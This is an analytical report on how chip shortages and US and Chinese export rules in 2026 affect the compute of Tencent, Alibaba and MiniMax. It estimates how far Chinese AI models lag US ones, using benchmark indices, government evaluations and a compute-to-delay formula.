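DeepSeek's operating data make this claim plausible. WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, handles more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.2 billion per second. If Tencent matched DeepSeek's speeds on the Ascend 950DT, and 1% of the tokens were output, it would need about 1,200 chips for prefill and 1,600 for decode. Peak hours would require several times as many. The estimate depends heavily on caching. If every input token were new, prefill alone would take about 44,000 chips. Tencent probably needs more chips than DeepSeek would for the same work, and WorkBuddy also uses larger models from other companies.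 Even so, tens of thousands of chips would be a small share of China's supply.

Tencent has also started selling more of its compute. In August it told investors it could resell compute it had paid for a few months earlier at a profit of over 30%, but would not do so. By November it was allocating more compute to chip rental and selling access to models, and its cloud revenue growth had risen from 21% to 35%. 卫夕指北 attributes the change partly to pressure from investors for quicker returns and partly to more efficient inference, which freed some capacity. A company can have spare chips for inference and still lack the large clusters of advanced chips it wants for training.

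Lau blamed the delay on the American rule, but Beijing could have shortened it. Tencent had received only about a tenth of the H200s that the United States allowed it to buy. The other 90,000 would have given it a large training cluster in mainland China, where the remote-access rule doesn't apply.

### What the cloud companies are spending

Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times as much as a year earlier. Tencent's results filing, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), defines capital expenditure as mainly spending on computer equipment, software, data centres, land, offices and intellectual property other than media content, so the figure covers more than AI chips.

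| Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Tencent | Alibaba |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 | about 32 |
| April–June 2026 | 52.8 | 67.7 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 50.5 |

The sixfold increase exaggerates the trend because Tencent spent unusually little in the third quarter of 2025. Over the first nine months of the year, it spent 166.2 billion yuan, 2.8 times the 59.6 billion it spent in the same period a year earlier.

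The figure also seems to leave out most of what Tencent pays to rent compute. 卫夕指北 says that Tencent counts advance payments for compute as operating costs in its cash-flow accounts. Free cash flow was −69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter, but would have been 16.9 billion without the advance payments. Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, slightly more than capital expenditure. They helped turn Tencent's net cash of 58.2 billion yuan in June into net debt of 13.7 billion in September.

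Cash payments for capital expenditure were lower than the headline figure, at 65.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Mitchell expected them to stay near this level through 2027 and then probably fall. Lau said equipment prices were high in 2026 and would stay high in 2027, so part of the increase in spending pays for the same equipment at higher prices.

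### Alibaba's forecast and its own chips

On its call a day after Tencent's, Alibaba told investors that cloud revenue growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more in 2028. Ganglani attributes the forecast to Eddie Wu, the chief executive, while 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026) attributes it to Toby Xu, the chief financial officer. 中财网 also specifies that the 30% to 45% range is for fiscal 2028 (April 2027 to March 2028). Wu said Alibaba might reduce its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity.

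Alibaba expects growth to recover when T-Head, its chip subsidiary, produces more of its Zhenwu accelerators. The text of the opening remarks in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026) gives this schedule:

| Chip | Schedule |
| --- | --- |
| Zhenwu M890 | Available in linked systems since August 2026, now in large-scale commercial use |
| Zhenwu V900 | Mass production from the first quarter of 2027, clusters in large-scale commercial use from the second |
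| Zhenwu J900 | 2028 |

Alibaba says the V900 has three times the computing performance of the M890. Based on the written results, 程 (2026) reports in *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* that V900 systems will launch in the first quarter. This fits the schedule above if large-scale use begins a few months after the launch. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) puts mass production of the J900 in 2027, but this looks like a mistake, because the opening remarks give 2027 for the V900 and 2028 for the J900.

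The accounts differ more seriously about training. Ganglani quotes Wu as saying that T-Head's current chips "are already capable" of fully supporting the training of ultra-large models. In 中财网's account, a different executive said that the chips could do this in the first quarter of 2027, so any delay to Alibaba's products would be short.

The opening remarks fit the later date better. In them, Alibaba mentions ultra-large training only in connection with the V900, whose production starts in that quarter. It says it is already training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips, but doesn't give the model's size or the number of chips. Even early 2027 may be optimistic for the largest runs, since Alibaba doesn't expect large-scale commercial use of V900 clusters until the second quarter.

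Alibaba also has less public evidence for its claim than companies that train on Huawei chips. Meituan has released LongCat-2.0, and China Telecom trained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, a Global Times article by Chi and Xu (2026). A finished Qwen model trained entirely on T-Head chips would be much stronger evidence than a remark on an earnings call.

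The recovery in 2028 depends on chip production as well as design, and T-Head has to compete with Huawei for scarce memory. Xu forecast that cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028 if T-Head's output grew as planned.

### The revenue Alibaba could lose

Alibaba's guidance implies a rough revenue shortfall. Its AI cloud and compute segment earned 60.97 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026). Four such quarters would bring in about 244 billion yuan. The shortfall compared with the earlier expectation of 50% growth is:

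shortfall = annual revenue × (50% − new growth rate)

| Growth in the following year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Shortfall (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 366 | – |
| 45% | 354 | 12 |
| 30% | 317 | 49 |

The shortfall is 12 billion to 49 billion yuan ($1.8 billion to $7.3 billion). It is about 40% smaller if the guidance covers only recurring revenue from external customers, which was about 36.6 billion yuan in the quarter.

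This can't be converted into a quantity of lost compute, because the revenue from a chip depends on how Alibaba uses it. For example, 47,000 Ascend 950DTs would bring in 49 billion yuan a year if each earned revenue at the same rate as DeepSeek's did in the two hours it reported. A company that rents out the chips without a model would probably earn less from each and need many more to bring in the same amount. Alibaba's cloud revenue also includes storage and other services that don't use accelerators.

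Prices further complicate the conversion between revenue and compute. If a shortage raises prices, Alibaba could lose a lot of compute but little revenue. Its revenue could also fall short even with all the chips it wants, if competition lowers the price of tokens. Alibaba also has to divide its chips between customers and its own models. It could protect cloud revenue by training Qwen more slowly, and the lost compute would then not appear in its accounts.

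The 50% baseline is also uncertain. Alibaba might have missed or exceeded that target without the new rule, and executives have a reason to set targets they expect to beat.

### MiniMax's 55-fold efficiency gain

MiniMax released its M4 model in early December. On 6 December its founder, Yan Junjie, said M4 was probably the best model in China but that the company scored it only 50 out of 100. Chi and Xu report that he named limited compute as the biggest constraint on building it.

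证券时报's *直击MiniMax伙伴日* gives a more specific reason for the score: M4 had less reinforcement learning than MiniMax wanted. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful behaviour more likely. MiniMax finished pretraining two months before the release and spent the time since on reinforcement learning.

Yan said that reinforcement learning used 20% of the company's compute and that the next version would raise this to 50%. In its own announcement, MiniMax (2026) gives the figure as 20% of pretraining compute. If pretraining stays the same size, the total compute for the two stages would rise by 25% if reinforcement learning grew to half of pretraining compute, or by 67% if it grew to half of the total. Either way, a better version needs more compute, so Yan's two explanations are compatible.

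Yan also said that M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months. Chi and Xu don't say what he was measuring. MiniMax's announcement describes smaller gains compared with its previous version:

| Change | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Cache memory per token | 4 times smaller |
| Prefill throughput | 4.48 times higher |
| Decode throughput | 8 times higher |

Most of this comes from a new attention mechanism that reads only selected parts of the preceding text. MiniMax also moves most of the cache from HBM to solid-state drives, which are much slower but cheap and plentiful. Its software predicts which parts of the cache the model will need and loads them while the chip is processing the previous layer.

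The 55-fold figure may compare the finished serving system with an early, untuned one, because M4 had just finished pretraining two months earlier. Serving performance for DeepSeek's V4 improved even more in the weeks after its release. MiniMax can't expect a 55-fold gain every two months, since the easiest improvements come first.

These gains can offset a shortage of chips for inference. A company that gets eight times as many tokens from each chip can serve the same users with an eighth of the chips. Moving the cache out of HBM also reduces the need for that memory, which is China's scarcest component. Faster inference also speeds up reinforcement learning, because the model generates a lot of text during that stage of training.

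They do much less for pretraining. M4 uses 66 billion parameters for each token, so pretraining takes about 400 billion operations per token before counting attention, and a more efficient attention mechanism saves none of them. The effect on a developer's total compute depends on how much of its work speeds up:

overall gain = 1 ÷ (share of work unaffected + share affected ÷ gain on that share)

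MiniMax says reinforcement learning and evaluation account for 30% to 40% of its research and development compute. If all of that work ran 55 times faster and everything else stayed the same, the overall speedup would be only 1.4 to 1.6 times. The actual speedup could be higher if other changes also speed up pretraining, or lower because reinforcement learning includes updates to the model as well as text generation.

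Better software also doesn't close the gap between chips if developers can use it on both. MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model, on Nvidia's GB300 at 100 tokens per second per user. This comparison changes both the model and the chip. DeepSeek compared the 950DT with Nvidia's B200 using the same model and found the 950DT far slower at typical loads. M4 would therefore probably run much faster on a GB300 than on a 950DT.

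有机大橘子 (2026) argues in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* that scarce compute isn't an absolute bottleneck. The review cites Anthropic's statement that most of its Claude training runs in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. LongCat-2.0 took about a tenth of that, so runs of this size may be within reach of the largest Chinese companies. But a developer also needs compute for experiments, failed runs and serving users. 凤凰网's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026) argues more modestly that efficiency allows more training with limited resources but doesn't remove the limit. Yan Junjie described efficiency as a precondition for advancing the frontier and plans to use the savings for more reinforcement learning.

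### A shortage older than the rule

Chinese developers were short of compute well before November 2026. DeepSeek reportedly had too few Nvidia chips to improve R2 in mid-2025. Tencent's capital expenditure fell to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter of that year, from an average of 23 billion in the previous two quarters. Both the United States and China were restricting the H20 at the time, so a lack of chips may explain part of the fall, although Tencent gave no reason in its filing.

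The shortage continued in 2026, when prices for Huawei's 950PR rose and DeepSeek's founder told investors the company lacked compute. In August, Tencent said it could resell compute at a 30% profit, which shows that market prices had risen by roughly that much within months.

Chi and Xu cite industry data that put China's AI compute at 2,592 exaFLOP/s (billions of billions of operations per second) at the end of September, up 146% in a year. That would be about 2.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The shortage persisted, so demand must have grown even faster. Wu told investors that global demand for compute would exceed supply for several years.

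Chinese companies had often trained models on foreign chips, many of them in rented data centres, and then served the models on domestic chips. The American rule of November mainly added a new threat to training, at a time when domestic chips were becoming good enough for much of the inference.

### What the companies gain from their statements

Investors and officials in China and the United States pay attention to what these companies say about chips. Tencent's admission of a delay and Alibaba's lower forecast are fairly credible because both are bad news for shareholders. But the companies benefit from blaming an outside cause, and investors can't easily tell how much of a slowdown is due to the rule.

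Their praise of domestic chips deserves more scepticism. Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, so it has a direct financial interest in persuading investors that T-Head's chips can train the largest models. Support for Chinese chips also matches Beijing's policy. Lau's prediction that American controls would speed up China's chip industry may well be right, but it could also discourage Washington from imposing more.

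The companies are also freer to criticise Washington than Beijing, whose approval they need to import H200s. Their focus on the American rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule reduces their compute more than Beijing's import limits do.

MiniMax, which is also publicly traded, benefits from describing its compute as scarce. The shortage makes M4 look like a greater achievement and suggests that the next model will be better once the company has more chips. But MiniMax plans to increase reinforcement learning, and outsiders can check whether it did when that model comes out.

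### Nvidia budgets for 2027

Before any changes, Tencent planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to four unnamed people cited in EconoTimes' *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance Weigh Shifting Part of 2027 Nvidia-Related Spending* (2026). Tencent may move up to half of its Nvidia-related budget, which also covers other hardware and computing services, to domestic suppliers. Alibaba, which spends more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad, and ByteDance are also adjusting their plans. None of the three had made a final decision by early December.

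At about $40,000 per B300, 30 billion yuan would buy 112,000 chips, or 257,000 H100e. The table shows what would happen if Tencent spent half of that money on Ascend 950DTs instead, at two possible prices.

| Use of 15 billion yuan | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia B300s at $40,000 | 56,000 | 129,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 | 112,000 | 57,000 |
| Ascend 950DTs at $9,000 | 249,000 | 127,000 |

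At the higher price, Tencent would lose 72,000 H100e on paper. At the lower price it would lose almost nothing, but it would have to buy the equivalent of more than three-quarters of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, leaving fewer for other Chinese developers.

The companies still seek Nvidia chips abroad. EconoTimes reports that Nscale, a British cloud provider, has signed agreements worth about $3 billion with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Tencent's part covers about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, far above the threshold at which a supplier needs an American licence. ByteDance is leasing capacity in Iceland and Norway. The four people said that most of the money for Nvidia chips would go to domestic suppliers if the companies lost all access to those chips, which suggests that Tencent would still prefer to spend at least half of it on Nvidia if Washington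 allows.

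## What the lost compute means for the US–China model gap

In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about five months behind the best American ones. The H200s that China didn't import and the foreign compute it may lose under the US rule of November 2026 could widen that gap by roughly one to two and a half months, mainly for models released from 2027 on. The estimate is rough because compute has so far been a poor predictor of how far Chinese models trail.

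### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. American developers have held the record since at least 2023, so the trend line for the best score shows roughly when they reached any given score. The table uses this line to estimate when they reached the scores of five Chinese models, each of which had the highest Chinese score when it came out. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.

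| Chinese model | Release | ECI | When the US trend line reached that score | Lag (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | August 2025 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5.1 |

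An older Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, found that Chinese models had lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Kimi K3's estimated lag is shorter than that average, but the 90% interval for its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months, so the apparent narrowing since April could be partly noise.

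The estimated gap also depends on the method. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, two models rarely have the same score, so a Chinese model has to be compared with the American one just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend. For Kimi K3, these comparisons give 4.4, 5.3 and 5.1 months. Dividing the 5.1 points between it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the top US model at the time, by 14 points a year also gives 4.4 months. The methods don't always agree this well. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months, and by 8 points, which would be seven months at 14 points a year.

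Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in its newsletter of 11 November, about 6 points above the trend line for the American frontier that week. Kimi K3 was still the top Chinese model in Epoch AI's data of 1 September. If Chinese models have gained 14 points a year since July, the best would score about 163 in early December. That is 11 points below Fable 5.2, or more than nine months of progress at the usual rate. But Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, so the best Chinese model would have taken only six months longer to reach about the same score. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds data (DeepSeek-V3.2 has gained almost 2 points), so comparing scores from different months adds some error.

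Other private measures made the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated a performance shortfall of 6% in June, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was 2.7% in Stanford University's AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). These percentages don't convert into months, because when leading models all score close to the maximum on a test, the percentage gap between them is small however long the weaker one took to reach its score.

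Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag US ones by six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* also cites the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranked Kimi K3 above Claude Opus 4.8, a model only seven weeks older. Kimi K3's ECI score is slightly below Opus 4.8's, but the difference is well within the margin of error. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* is more sceptical, arguing that the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use and that its preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

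### What government tests found

Government evaluators have generally found larger gaps than the most optimistic private rankings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be about eight months behind the American frontier. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and that V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5. On the ECI, V4-Pro's lag is about nine months.

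CAISI and the ECI differ more on how Chinese models compare with each other. CAISI considered V4-Pro the best Chinese model and scored it about 200 points above Kimi K2.5. On the scale in a later CAISI report, 200 points would mean about three times the odds of solving a task. On the ECI, the two models are only 1 point apart, and Kimi K2.6 ranks above both.

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI also found V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with V4's costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

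The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured a smaller lag in cybersecurity. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes its finding that V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on 70 tests of specific skills, but almost seven months behind when it had to chain those skills into a long attack.

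Kimi K3 also had trouble with the hardest cyber tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models averaged 28.5. In a test of writing exploits for 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best US models did so for about 20 of them.

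The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) as a possible explanation. That would make sense if Moonshot had relied on the public versions of American models, because their safeguards block much of this work and leave little for another model to learn from.

### Converting missing chips into months

A simple formula links lost compute to delay. Suppose the compute used to train frontier models grows g-fold each year, and a developer has k times less than it would otherwise have had. It reaches any given amount of training compute later, by the time it takes growth to make up a factor of k:

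delay in months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

If k is 2 and g is 4, the delay is six months. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) says that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's estimates for two of the largest runs, OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, imply growth of slightly less than fourfold a year. The table shows both rates. For China-wide losses, k is measured relative to the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese developers had at the start of 2026.

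| Case | k | Delay if g = 5 (months) | Delay if g = 4 (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei's 2026 chips fall short of their specifications | 1.05–1.07 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.4–0.6 |
| 600,000 to 900,000 H200s not imported | 1.21–1.32 | 1.4–2.1 | 1.7–2.4 |
| Operations abroad withdraw half or all of the rented compute under the US rule | 1.16–1.38 | 1.1–2.4 | 1.3–2.8 |
| Missing H200s and withdrawn rentals together | 1.41–1.82 | 2.6–4.5 | 3.0–5.2 |
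| McGuire's scenario of three million H200s | 2.04 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| One developer pays 50% more to train on Chinese chips | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| One developer replaces each H800 with a single Ascend 910C | 2.5 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Delays from separate losses add up, so the total can be divided between the two governments. Beijing was responsible for at least two-thirds of the missing H200s, so its share of the delay is about one to two months if g is 5. Washington is responsible for the loss of rented compute, which would add a similar delay. The formula doesn't cover one-off delays at a single company, such as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends.

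The formula assumes that a model's capability depends only on its training compute. It also assumes that companies spread the shortage evenly, so that a country with 20% less compute uses 20% less in each training run. Finally, it treats k as constant, but if Chinese training compute grew only threefold a year while American training compute grew fivefold, k would increase by two-thirds each year and the lag would grow by almost four months a year.

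If training compute grew more slowly, every delay would be longer. China's total AI compute grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026, and the compute for single runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. With g at 2.5, losing both H200s and rented compute would set Chinese developers back five to eight months. But American models would also improve more slowly, so the capability gap wouldn't be any wider.

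### How well the formula fits past models

If compute determined capability as directly as the formula assumes, Chinese models would be much further behind than they are. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as many, for GPT-5, which came out three months earlier. If g is 5, the formula predicts a lag of 20 months, but the actual lag was about six months. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if the true number were a third of that, the formula would predict a lag of 12 months.

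An even starker case in the same data is DeepSeek's R1, which scores slightly higher than Grok 3 even though Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1. DeepSeek probably made much better use of its compute, but that can't explain the whole result, because two models from the same months can also differ in how much their developers trained them to reason.

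National totals fit the historical average lag of seven months a little better. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) puts US AI supercomputing capacity at about five times China's, which converts to a lag of 12 months if g is 5.

The real lag has therefore been about 30% to 60% of what the formula predicts. Scaling the predicted delay from losing both H200s and rented compute by these percentages shortens it from 2.6–4.5 months to about 1–2.5 months. That is 1 to 3 points on the ECI, less than the width of Kimi K3's 90% interval, so the index may not show the effect clearly even if the estimate is right.

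### Why the effect could be small

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If they double or triple what each operation achieves every year, a developer that learns the new methods as quickly as its rivals catches up sooner. With better methods making each operation a times as useful each year, the formula becomes:

delay in months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(g × a)

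If g is 5 and a is 3 (a value chosen only for illustration), halving a developer's compute delays it by 3.1 months instead of 5.2. Chinese developers can learn many of these methods from published research and from each other's open-weight models. T-Rex, for instance, started from DeepSeek's finished V4-Pro and so needed no pretraining of its own.

Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This lets them skip much of the trial and error that went into producing those answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap*, reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also had other explanations for the companies' progress. Distillation probably helps more with catching up than with overtaking,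 because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

Companies can also protect their most important training runs. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 100,000 H200s would need just over three weeks to perform as many operations as Epoch AI estimates were used to train GPT-5. The 10,000 H200s that several Chinese companies received would need almost eight months. A company with a small allocation would have to combine it with older or rented chips. China as a whole has more than enough compute for several runs of this size, but getting enough of it to one company is difficult. Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of Chinese developers share the country's chips, and that Baidu's chief executive has complained that China has too many language models.

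Money also explains some of the difference in compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage at Chinese start-ups partly to limited capital, and notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone. Alibaba has since sped up, making about $18 billion of capital expenditure in the six months to September 2026. Permission to import chips doesn't help a company that can't afford more of them, although the large orders for workstation cards suggest that this mostly applies to start-ups.

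### Why the effect could be larger

The final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. IFP thinks leading labs now use most of their development compute for internal research. Researchers have to test a new method in many small runs before they risk it in a large one, so a developer that cuts experiments to free compute for its large run will find fewer improvements for its next model. DeepSeek's founder has told investors of a similar problem. The value of a in the formula therefore depends partly on compute and may be lower in China.

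Reinforcement learning and serving also compete for chips. MiniMax said it had done less reinforcement learning on M4 than it wanted. A developer with more inference compute can let its models reason for longer on each question, which improves the answers without further training. It can also serve more customers, earn more and collect more usage data.

Timing is a stronger reason to think the H200s may have mattered. New chips take about a year to affect models, because companies have to install them, run experiments, pretrain a model and refine it. Moonshot must have built Kimi K3 mostly with compute it had by early 2026. The narrowing of the gap in mid-2026 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of H200s that Chinese companies would have received that year. Most of that effect would appear in 2027, along with the effect of the rented compute.

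Chinese developers may also be losing the ability to distill American models, which has helped keep the gap small. BFM.ru (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, and cites this crackdown alongside export controls and immature Chinese chips. If developers have been using American outputs to compensate for missing compute, losing both at once will hurt more than the past relationship between compute and capability suggests. A nine-month lag in late 2027 would be about four months longer than Kimi K3's, but the effect of the chips would be harder to isolate because some of the increase could come from better defences against distillation, or from a jump in American models like the one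 in November.

Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research says US chip curbs are delaying Chinese model development, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The article adds little evidence because it relies mainly on Tencent's and Alibaba's own announcements. The gap could plausibly widen in 2027 for all of these reasons, but lost compute alone probably wouldn't widen it by more than a few months.

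### IFP's scenarios for US and Chinese compute

In October 2025 IFP estimated how much AI compute each country would acquire in 2026 under different export policies. Nvidia was then hoping to sell China the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the performance of a B300. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would get than China. Supply is elastic if chipmakers produce extra chips for China, and inelastic if every chip sold to China is one fewer for everyone else.

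| Scenario for 2026 | Elastic supply | Inelastic supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No exports and no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of US chips | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative sales, with China as important to Nvidia as before 2022 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline sales, with Chinese companies stockpiling | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive sales by all US chip companies | 1.6 | 0.9 (China ahead) |

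IFP expected US companies to produce chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, three-quarters of them (5.17 million) for use in the United States, and Chinese companies to produce the equivalent of 167,000. The ratio of 31 is 5.17 million divided by 167,000.

IFP's figure for China's new compute, about 630,000 H100e at its own conversion rate, now looks too low. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.1 million H100e for all Chinese chipmakers. Adding 100,000 delivered H200s and about 300,000 H100e of smuggled chips brings China to 1.5 million and reduces the American advantage in new compute to a factor of about 13. This assumes smuggling continued at ChinaTalk's estimated rate for 2025. Another 600,000 to 900,000 H200s would have reduced the factor to 8 or 9.

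These ratios exaggerate the difference in what developers can use because they compare only one year's purchases. They leave out older chips and count compute that Chinese companies rent abroad as belonging to other countries. The most extreme scenarios also depend on a chip that the US government never approved for China.

IFP expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or limited if Beijing cared about not falling further behind, because domestic chips couldn't meet demand. IFP was right about the shortage, but Beijing kept most of the H200s out anyway. Either Beijing thought the loss was tolerable, or it gave more weight to protecting Chinese chipmakers than IFP had assumed.

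### Whether sales to China take chips from American buyers

IFP argues that making new H200s for China would also reduce the compute available in the United States. The H200 uses the same type of memory stack as Nvidia's stronger B200, and both need production capacity at TSMC. Memory, advanced logic wafers and packaging were sold out for much or all of 2026. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, presumably because an H200 has six memory stacks and a B200 has eight. Because each B200 is much faster, American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much compute as China gained.

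This argument is much weaker for chips that already exist, as IFP acknowledges. Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made another 250,000 by early March 2026. Few customers outside China wanted to buy them. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. But companies were still eager to rent H200s, and the median rental price rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so some American buyers might have bought the chips at a lower price.

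Displacement would have only a modest effect on the model gap. IFP estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, which is roughly 15 million H100e if King's figure for worldwide sales is right. If Nvidia made a million new H200s for China, China's 2.8 million H100e would grow by 36%, or 2.3 months by the delay formula if g is 5. The United States would lose 1.7 million H100e, or 11%, which adds another 0.9 months. Both figures would shrink as the two countries add chips. Nvidia had already used the production capacity for most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong before the end of 2025, so Beijing's refusal to admit them did little to increase the supply of B200s.

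### Whether scarcity helps Chinese chips and software

Others argue that going without Nvidia chips will strengthen China, because it gives domestic chipmakers guaranteed customers and forces developers to become more efficient. Tencent's president has made a similar prediction about chips. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long warned that Chinese companies are close competitors. He said in 2025 that China was "right behind us", but he had a commercial interest because he was trying to sell chips to Chinese companies at the time.

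Huawei's output gives this view some support. IFP expected Huawei to make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 235,000 to 610,000 H100e. Epoch AI now estimates 880,000 H100e. Without the 950PR, the Ascend chip that needs no HBM, the total would be about 500,000, well within IFP's range. Huawei got past its worst bottleneck faster than IFP had expected by designing a useful chip around cheaper memory.

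But that was a response to the HBM shortage that US controls caused. Keeping H200s out of China doesn't give Huawei more memory or better chipmaking machines. IFP adds that Beijing can guarantee demand for domestic chips in other ways, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. And since Huawei's chips already sell out, more customers would do little to raise its production in the short term.

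The case is stronger for software. In large pretraining runs, a 910C has done about 40% of the work of an H800, although its peak rate is 76% as high. If developers closed that whole gap on the 1.6 million H100e of Ascends that Huawei will have made by the end of 2026, they would add the equivalent of about 750,000 H100e in training, roughly as much as the missing H200s. They probably won't close it that quickly, and better software can't remove the part that comes from the H800's 8-bit arithmetic. Still, every company that has to train on Ascends finds and fixes problems that would otherwise slow down the next company.

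Developers could have done some of this work even with more Nvidia chips, and LongCat-2.0 and DeepInfer show that several had started before November 2026. A shortage gives them more reason to do it but leaves them less compute for everything else. Blablová and Rahman expected in 2025 that the higher cost of using Chinese chips would put China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. Huawei has since worked around part of its memory shortage, and Chinese developers have trained much larger models on its chips, so the disadvantage may be smaller than they expected, but it is unlikely to disappear within three years.
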